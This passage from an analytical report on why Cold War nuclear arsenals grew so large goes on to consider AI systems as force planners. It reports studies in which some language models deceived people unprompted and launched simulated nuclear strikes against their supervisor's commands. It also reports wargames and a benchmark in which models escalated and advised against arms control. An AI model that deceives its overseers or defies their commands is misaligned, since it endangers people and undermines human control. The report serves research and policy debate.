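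In October 1953 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed that the first priority in a war should be enemy forces attacking the United States or its allies, and that unrestricted attacks should come only in retaliation for similar ones. Eisenhower preferred the existing, vaguer wording. In March 1954 he said that in a general war "one simply could not be meticulous as to the methods". Rosenberg thinks Eisenhower wanted Soviet leaders to have no doubt about the American response and believed that a more terrible war would be easier to deter. Eisenhower also wanted to avoid helping Democrats who accused him of weakness.

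NATO strategy added to the demand. In the mid-1950s the allies agreed to use nuclear weapons "from the outset" if the Soviet Union attacked. Between 1952 and 1958 the number of nuclear weapons set aside for NATO's commanders rose from 80 to more than 3,500. Army leaders then calculated that they and the allies would need 151,000 weapons, 104,000 of them for the battlefield. No president approved anything close to that, but the Army was working from a strategy that its government had endorsed.

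### Bottom up and top down

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista compared how the United States and the Soviet Union developed new weapons, using designers' memoirs, declassified intelligence and Khrushchev's taped recollections. In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), he found that American innovations came "from the bottom", from researchers and officers who then looked for support, while Soviet innovations came "from the top", in response to foreign developments. In the article *How technology fuels the arms race*, he added that secrecy and rigid hierarchy discouraged Soviet invention but let leaders concentrate resources and mass-produce an answer to an American weapon.

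This would mean that organizational interest explains much of the American buildup, while action and reaction explains the Soviet one. The Soviet Union deployed MIRVed ICBMs about five years after the United States did, which supports this view, but the Soviet R-7 flew successfully before the American Atlas, which does not fit it.

The interviews with retired Soviet officials in the early 1990s weakened his contrast by showing that Soviet designers and factory directors had also pressed for missiles from below. Burr observes that each side feared the other's strategy and thought it needed the option to strike preemptively. The two countries therefore reacted to each other's intentions as well as to the number of missiles, and Wohlstetter's comparison could not measure the reaction to intentions.

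### Planners who did what presidents asked

Edward Kaplan, a retired Air Force intelligence officer, makes the strongest case that the military served faithfully in *To Kill Nations* (2015). He argues that a force built to win a nuclear war fitted the policies of Truman and Eisenhower. SAC planned to destroy Soviet industry, and later Soviet nuclear forces, quickly enough to limit American deaths. He thinks a meaningful victory was possible in the early and mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union had few ways to hit the United States. He concludes that between 1945 and 1963 "responsible men made good decisions about hard issues".

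In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing a Review of Kaplan and Another Kaplan*, Heather Venable compares Edward Kaplan with Fred Kaplan. Edward Kaplan likens Eisenhower's generals to a "pit bull" on a leash, whose belligerence made the president's threats believable. Kennedy, in Edward Kaplan's account, wanted generals who stayed quiet until he gave a command, and the Air Force's plans no longer suited him. Fred Kaplan thinks overkill came largely from competing bureaucratic interests and the wish to keep money flowing. Venable finds that Edward Kaplan's sympathetic account challenges this view but does not refute it.

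His case is good for the early 1950s but weaker by 1960. Eisenhower approved the aim of prevailing and the mix of targets. But by 1960 Eisenhower also wanted a plan limited to deterrence, and officers who knew this could have offered him a smaller plan.

### Deliberate competition

Historians who study the 1970s and 1980s put more weight on strategy. Gavin's *Rethinking the Bomb* brings together work by several of them. Niccolò Petrelli and Giordana Pulcini found that the Nixon and Ford administrations "actively sought to transcend nuclear parity". John Mauer argues that American leaders used arms control to limit weapons in which the Soviets were strong while competing in technologies where the United States led. James Cameron writes that Nixon hated the idea of mutual vulnerability even as he signed agreements based on it.

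If they are right, much of what looked like bureaucratic excess was policy, and the officers who built accurate missiles and tracked submarines were carrying it out. This argument explains the quality of American forces after 1970 better than their quantity. The stockpile had already peaked in 1967, and thousands of the strategic warheads added later had little ability to destroy hardened targets.

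### The predictions and the record

| Explanation | Requirements should follow | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful service | The guidance from political leaders, falling when it changes | Requests that stay high after leaders ask for less |
| Organizational interest | Budgets and missions | An organization that gives up forces without compensation |
| Action and reaction | The other side's forces, actual or expected | Building that continues when the other side stops, or stops when it continues |

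The next table applies these predictions to cases from both countries.

| Case | Faithful service | Organizational interest | Action and reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC's 1956 request for 3,400 aim points | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The 1957 order to produce both Thor and Jupiter | Does not fit | Fits | Partly fits |
| McNamara's steady missile total under three different justifications, 1961–1963 | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |
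| MIRVs on American missiles | Fits | Fits | Partly fits |
| No new American silos as the Soviets pulled ahead | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Production of both the SS-17 and the SS-19 | Does not fit | Fits | Partly fits |
| Missiles that Ustinov bought to keep a factory working | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |
| The halving of American strategic requirements, 1989–1991 | Fits | Does not fit | Partly fits |

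Five of the eight cases fit two or three of the explanations, at least in part. SAC's 1956 request, for example, followed Eisenhower's policy, enlarged SAC and anticipated new Soviet bases, so it does not favor any one explanation. Each of the other three cases fits only one. McNamara's missile total and Ustinov's purchases fit organizational interest, and the halt in American silo building fits faithful service.

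Changes over time are more useful for telling these explanations apart. Until 1961 the Joint Chiefs sent their warhead requirements to the Atomic Energy Commission through a liaison committee, a task McNamara's office then took over. The Chiefs' requirements that year would have doubled the stockpile of about 23,000 warheads by 1970, but under McNamara it leveled off at a little over 30,000. The services obeyed, as the faithful service explanation predicts, but their requests stayed high, as the organizational interest explanation predicts.

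The war plan also did not shrink after Kennedy and McNamara asked for alternatives to an all-out attack. This is weaker evidence against faithful service than it seems. According to Rosenberg, the Joint Chiefs made clear that they would have valued a formal statement of war aims, but neither Kennedy nor Johnson issued one. The planners were told to prepare new options but not to use fewer weapons.

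The action-reaction explanation fits the American arsenal best at the start and end of the Cold War. American planners added Soviet bomber bases to their target list after the Soviet test of 1949, and the collapse of the Warsaw Pact removed thousands of targets. The explanation fits worst in between, when the American stockpile shrank as the Soviet stockpile grew.

Some causes fit none of the three. The planners left out fire damage mainly because their methods had grown out of wartime research on blast. That was a routine of the kind Allison described, and it raised requirements whether or not anyone wanted a bigger budget.

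### When duty and interest agree

The most direct evidence of self-interest at SAC is Admiral Johnson's remark, in his 1980 oral history for the U.S. Naval Institute, that its officers wanted overkill for the sake of prestige and a larger budget. He had worked with these officers as deputy director of the joint planning staff and could see how many weapons they wanted, but he had to infer why. He had also led the Navy group that argued for a much smaller force in 1957, and the Navy stood to gain if SAC's requirements fell. The Air Force's budget fits his account, rising from $11.5 billion in 1954 to $18.6 billion in 1960, an increase of about 25 percent after inflation, according to the Cato Institute. But it would also have risen if SAC's officers had cared only about the country, because Eisenhower had given them the main task in a war.

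Allison had anticipated this difficulty. In a passage Rhodes quotes, he wrote that people who make their careers in an organization come to see its health as "vital to the national interest". An officer who believes this sees no conflict between his duty and his budget. Jeffrey Michaels's 2018 review of *To Kill Nations* makes a similar point about the Air Force and the Navy. Each had identified its own mission as the most vital contribution to national security, so each had to dismiss rival arguments whatever their merit. The Navy condemned the bombing of cities in 1949 and defended it ten years later, when its own missile could reliably hit little else, but most of its officers were probably sincere both times.

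A service's interests could also shape the instructions that planners then faithfully followed. The National Security Council's 1948 policy gave planners permission to plan freely, but Rosenberg reports that the council based it on an Air Force paper that argued forcefully against limiting military options. Civilian officials, including George Kennan of the State Department, endorsed the policy.

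Serving the country and protecting one's organization can be told apart as motives only when they conflict. Some officials put the country first. Butler recommended abolishing his own command, and Burke sent experienced officers to a planning staff he had opposed. Others protected their organization or its work. Power destroyed the material from war games of his own plan, and Batzel blocked corrections to Teller's claims about the X-ray laser. These cases are too few to show which behavior was more common.

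### What would have remained without self-interest

How much of the overbuilding came from institutional self-interest is a matter of judgment, because nobody can test how the Cold War would have gone without it. Some of the excess would certainly have been avoided. The American services would not have needed both the Thor and Jupiter missiles, and the Soviet Union would not have bought missiles to keep factories busy. The Army and Navy might have given up some of their nuclear missions.

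Civilians twice reviewed the American military's work and kept roughly half of it, which helps with a rough estimate for the American side. In 1961 McNamara recommended 1,887 missiles when the services wanted 3,569. Thirty years later, Miller's civilians cut the strategic weapons that the war plan required by about half.

Both comparisons are imperfect. McNamara chose numbers that he thought Congress and the services would accept, so a completely disinterested review might have chosen lower ones. But much of what the civilians cut came from caution and broad readings of vague guidance, and selfless officers could also have been cautious and read the guidance broadly. Selfless services would also have had less reason to challenge each other's requirements, and the Navy's criticism of SAC was among the best available.

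Probably half to two-thirds of the American excess over what retaliation required would have remained. The president would still have wanted to prevail in a war and to defend Europe with nuclear weapons. Planners would still have aimed at Soviet forces, set high damage goals and made cautious assumptions about what they did not know. The Soviet share was probably smaller, because industry had so much influence over production, but the evidence is too thin to estimate it. Fear of an American first strike and the wish to match the United States would still have produced a very large Soviet force.

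## AI planners serving rival states

Even if the officers had been selfless, half to two-thirds of the excess in the American arsenal would probably have remained. AI systems could be more selfless than the officers were, since they have no careers to protect. No government is known to have handed nuclear force planning to AI, but Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI tools into their conventional forces and nuclear command systems.

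Suppose two rival states each rely on AI systems for the work that SAC's planners, the Soviet General Staff and McNamara's analysts once did, and that these systems are loyal in the sense this report uses for officers. AI researchers call such systems aligned.

Today's systems do not reliably meet that standard. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models in simulations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that some of the models deceived people without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Assuming that AI planners are loyal is therefore generous, but it shows which causes of the buildup would remain even if they were.

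### The old drivers with new planners

SAC's requirements grew partly because several specialists each added a safety margin, and the margins multiplied. A single AI system could carry the full range of estimates through the calculation and add one margin at the end. A White House adviser did something similar by hand in 1963, when he calculated how unlikely McNamara's pessimistic case was.

This would shrink the requirement only if leaders said how much certainty they wanted. If they told the system to guarantee retaliation in all circumstances, it would have to plan for cases as unlikely as that one, and it might find others that human planners had overlooked. If every agency used the same model, they might also all make the same mistake, such as omitting fire damage, and no rival service would notice it.

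Service budgets would matter much less if one AI system planned for the whole government. Such a system would have had little reason to recommend building both the Thor and Jupiter missiles. But the Air Force and the Navy would probably each want their own system, and a system that faithfully served the Navy would produce arguments for the Navy's programs. A secretary of defense would then lose the advantage McNamara got from his own analysts, because every service would have tireless analysts too.

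The weapons laboratories asked for new designs and tests partly because designers lost their skill without practice. AI would weaken this argument, since knowledge stored in software does not fade without practice. But the laboratories would still have staffs and budgets to protect, and faster design work would let them offer the armed services a wider choice of weapons.

AI would also bring in a new interested party, the companies that develop it. Fujimoto and Benz, citing Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, note that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. A company that sold planning systems to a defense ministry would profit from larger and more complicated plans, even if the systems were perfectly loyal to the ministry.

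Plans too complex for leaders to review are harder to predict. Kissinger waited seven years for a plan with smaller nuclear options. An AI planner might draft such options in a day, and a president could ask it why a target was on the list. Miller's staff found many unnecessary targets around 1990 by asking such questions.

But the president would rely on the AI planner's own explanations. Kimball warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgment, and warns that commanders who choose from an algorithm's menu of options may overlook better solutions. SIOP-63 already gave Kennedy a menu of five options. Planners with better tools might also write plans too intricate for anyone to check by hand. Leaders would probably need a second system, from a different developer, to check how the first had interpreted its instructions.

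Loyal AI systems seem least able to remove fear of the rival. Suppose that each of two states wants 400 warheads for retaliation, plus 0.9 of a warhead for every warhead the other has, to aim at its forces. Both planners calculate honestly and know the other side's numbers exactly. Each increase on one side justifies a slightly smaller increase on the other, and growth stops when

F = 400 + 0.9F

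where F is the number of warheads each side holds. The solution is 4,000. Now suppose that each planner doubts its intelligence reports and assumes the rival has 10 percent more warheads than it can see. The 0.9 becomes 0.99, and growth stops at 40,000. If each planner wants a full warhead or more for every one the rival has, growth never stops.

These numbers are invented, and budget limits would end a real race sooner. But the example shows how a modest allowance for uncertainty can multiply two arsenals tenfold, even if nobody lies or tries to protect a budget. This growth depends on the instruction to aim at the rival's forces. Without it, both states would stop at 400, whatever each believed about the other.

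AI could also make the fear more justified. If it helped one state find another's submarines and mobile missiles, a loyal planner in the second state would have good reason to ask for more of them.

### When loyal systems serve harmful institutions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that states, economies and cultures have served people's interests partly because they could not function without people. A state needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, so it had to take some account of what they wanted. If AI systems did this work, the state could pursue its own power with less regard for its citizens, even if every system did exactly what its operator intended.

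Nuclear history partly supports this argument. Shoup, Burke and Kistiakowsky all objected to parts of the war plan, and an AI staff would raise such objections only if someone had asked it to. But these objections changed little at the time, so losing them might also change little. Butler's review is the best counterexample, because the target list shrank after it.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied to the paper on the online forum LessWrong. He doubted that such a failure was plausible if developers could align individual systems with their designers' intentions at little extra cost, and he worried more about a few people using AI to seize power. His reply is persuasive within one country, where citizens and legislators could ask loyal AI advisers whether a policy was against their interests.

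The case for better advice is less persuasive when two countries are rivals. Eisenhower already suspected that the war plan went well beyond deterrence. Better advice would have confirmed his suspicion, but no adviser could have removed the Soviet missiles that worried him.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on nuclear decisions. In early experiments, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as the leaders of invented countries. Fujimoto and Benz report that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that some also fell into arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. These models are long out of date, but no later experiment described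 here came as close to studying an arms buildup.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games, totaling 329 turns, between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The two sides loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with 1,944 warheads and the other with 347. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

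Payne reports 95 percent for two different results, which has caused some confusion. Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95 percent of the games, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent. At least one side signaled in every game, and in 76 percent a model threatened a strategic attack. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that randomly made some moves more violent.

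No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession or withdrawal. The mildest action any model chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices.

The rules of the game explain part of this. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and territory decided the winner, so a model that gave way was likely to lose. Some scenarios also pushed the models toward violence. In one, they were told that the side that hesitated would face "total annihilation". But the rules did not fully determine how far the models escalated, since two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns under them without going beyond nuclear signaling.

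GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently under time pressure. Against the other models, it lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with a deadline, often by escalating sharply near the end. A government that tested a planner only in calm conditions could badly misjudge it.

In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 lost despite its nuclear superiority because its opponents did not expect it to use its weapons. Logan likewise found no significant advantage from superiority in real crises. But the games could not show whether a bigger arsenal would have helped, because none of the 30 actions let the models build weapons.

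### Advice on arms control

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington research institute) and the AI company Scale AI, tested a wider range of decisions. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about crises and 25 each about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, and stopping other states from acquiring them. The researchers produced 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model advised and adding sentences to the scenarios. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

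In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in 2 percent or more of its answers. The models gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts.

The arms control scenarios are more relevant to overbuilding. The question in each was whether a state should cooperate with an agreement to limit nuclear weapons or their spread.

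| Model | Recommended a nuclear threat or use in a crisis | Advised against arms control cooperation | Same arms control advice all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 54% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 53% | 57% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 41% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 69% | 86% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 72% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | 44% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 48% | 49% |
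| Qwen3 | 16% | 52% | 63% |

Five of the eight models advised against cooperation more often than not. Caution in a crisis did not predict support for arms control. Claude was among the models least inclined to nuclear threats, yet it rejected cooperation more often than five of the others.

The advice also depended on the country. On average, the models refused 60 percent of the time when advising the United States, 63 percent for China, 65 percent for Russia and 82 percent for North Korea. If advisers in Washington and Moscow decided independently at those rates, both would favor an agreement only about one time in seven. Two advisers judging the same proposal would probably both favor it more often than that.

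The test probably overstates the models' opposition, because it allowed only yes or no answers. In a small follow-up, the researchers also let the models answer "None of the above". The models chose this in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and each time they proposed conditional cooperation. The Joint Chiefs also made their support for the 1963 test ban conditional.

Every arms control prompt also included a comment from officials of the country concerned. In a scenario about a nuclear test ban, the officials warned that the treaty might give rival states an advantage. No version left out these comments, so nobody can tell how much they influenced the answers. The order of the choices affected the answers, with Llama picking whichever came second 65 percent of the time.

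All eight models advised countries without nuclear weapons against acquiring them in about 99 percent or more of their answers. They were much less willing to recommend limits to countries that already had the weapons. Some of that difference may reflect sound advice, since a nuclear power has more to lose from a bad agreement. Jensen and colleagues had no expert answers for comparison and do not claim that any answer was wrong.

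### How much the games can show

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, who both work on wargames, think people have read too much into experiments like Payne's. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), they argue that a wargame is a way to study human judgment under pressure, so we can learn about language models from a game between two of them, but very little about how a president or general would act.

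This is a good objection to using the games to predict human decisions. It matters less if AI systems will do the planning, because then a government needs to know how the models behave. Panda and Reddie accept that people can learn something about that from the games.

Panda and Reddie's explanation of why the models escalate also matters for force planning. Published writing on nuclear strategy deals mostly with threats and resolve, and much less with backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts would learn the threats but miss most of the doubts. If this explanation is right, an AI planner could be loyal to its government and still inherit the assumptions of the people who wrote the Cold War requirements.

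All the models in these experiments are older than the strongest systems available in October 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and Payne expected newer versions to replace his models soon. The results don't show whether newer models would be more or less cautious.

### A test of force planning

None of these experiments asked a model to decide how many weapons a country should build over many years. A useful test would put AI systems in charge of two rival states' forces for a simulated 30 years. Each year they would receive a budget and uncertain intelligence about the other side, and order weapons that took several years to arrive. They could also propose arms limits to each other.

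The researchers would change one condition at a time. They would tell some planners to deter an attack and others to prevail in a war, the aim that Eisenhower's officials set. Some states would have a single planner, and others would have one for each service. In some runs, the planners could inspect the rival's forces.

The test would mainly measure how many warheads could survive an attack and reach their targets, compared with a fixed yardstick such as the 400 that McNamara's analysts used. The planner's behavior might be most revealing halfway through, when the simulated president asked for a smaller force or the rival began to disarm. A loyal planner should then lower its requirement. SAC kept its targets even though several presidents wanted something smaller, and the test would show whether an AI system would do the same.

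The researchers would need many runs, since the models' answers often change. They would also need human experts playing the same game and a simple formula as a baseline. They should also disguise the setting, because the models were trained on accounts of the Cold War and might copy it or avoid its best-known mistakes.

### Commitments to human control

The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have all said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea, the other two nuclear-armed states, have not. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle together in November 2024.

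Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because the states haven't agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold each other to it. He wants the major nuclear powers to make a formal, preferably binding, commitment and to discuss automatic barriers in their command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He also proposes that military officials report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations and independent auditors check their practices.

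These measures could make an accidental war less likely, but they would do little to limit the size of the arsenals, because humans were in control throughout the Cold War buildup. To address overbuilding, a commitment would have to cover planning as well as launching. Leaders could promise, for example, to set damage goals and the total number of weapons themselves and leave only the calculations to AI systems.

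### Verification between rivals

Inspectors can count missiles the same way no matter who planned them. Under the INF Treaty, they had to tell the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked the same from outside, so they measured the neutrons coming from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that such methods depend on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently.

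A state could count its rival's warheads, but it would have no instrument for confirming what the rival's AI planner was trying to achieve. Researchers are studying the internal workings of AI systems to learn how they reach their answers, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI changes so quickly that a treaty might be out of date before negotiators finished it.

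That gap may matter less for nuclear weapons than for AI itself. The United States and the Soviet Union never inspected each other's war plans, yet they agreed to limit launchers and later warheads. With reliable inspections, the planners in the earlier example would not need to assume the rival had 10 percent more warheads than they could see. But the United States and Russia no longer inspect each other's forces, and China has never accepted limits that would require inspections.

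Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the threat of sabotage by rivals is meant to deter any state from trying to dominate AI. This might slow the development of AI, but it would also give each side's planners another attack to fear.

### Talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for two years. When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements.

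The two countries were also moving to restrict each other's access to AI. Quartz (2026) reported in July that the United States limited exports of advanced chips to China and was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese models. Chinese officials were discussing whether to restrict foreign access to their most capable systems.

The September summit in Washington produced a somewhat more definite result. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the American government had announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, 2026). The next exchange is due by November.

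A channel for incidents could help in a crisis if one side's AI system did something its government had not ordered, but it would not limit how many weapons either country builds. Kimball had hoped that the summit would also open high-level talks on reducing nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. The new dialogue could take up both subjects, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes a previous round that was calm and constructive in tone and ended without a joint statement, a shared project or any new rules.
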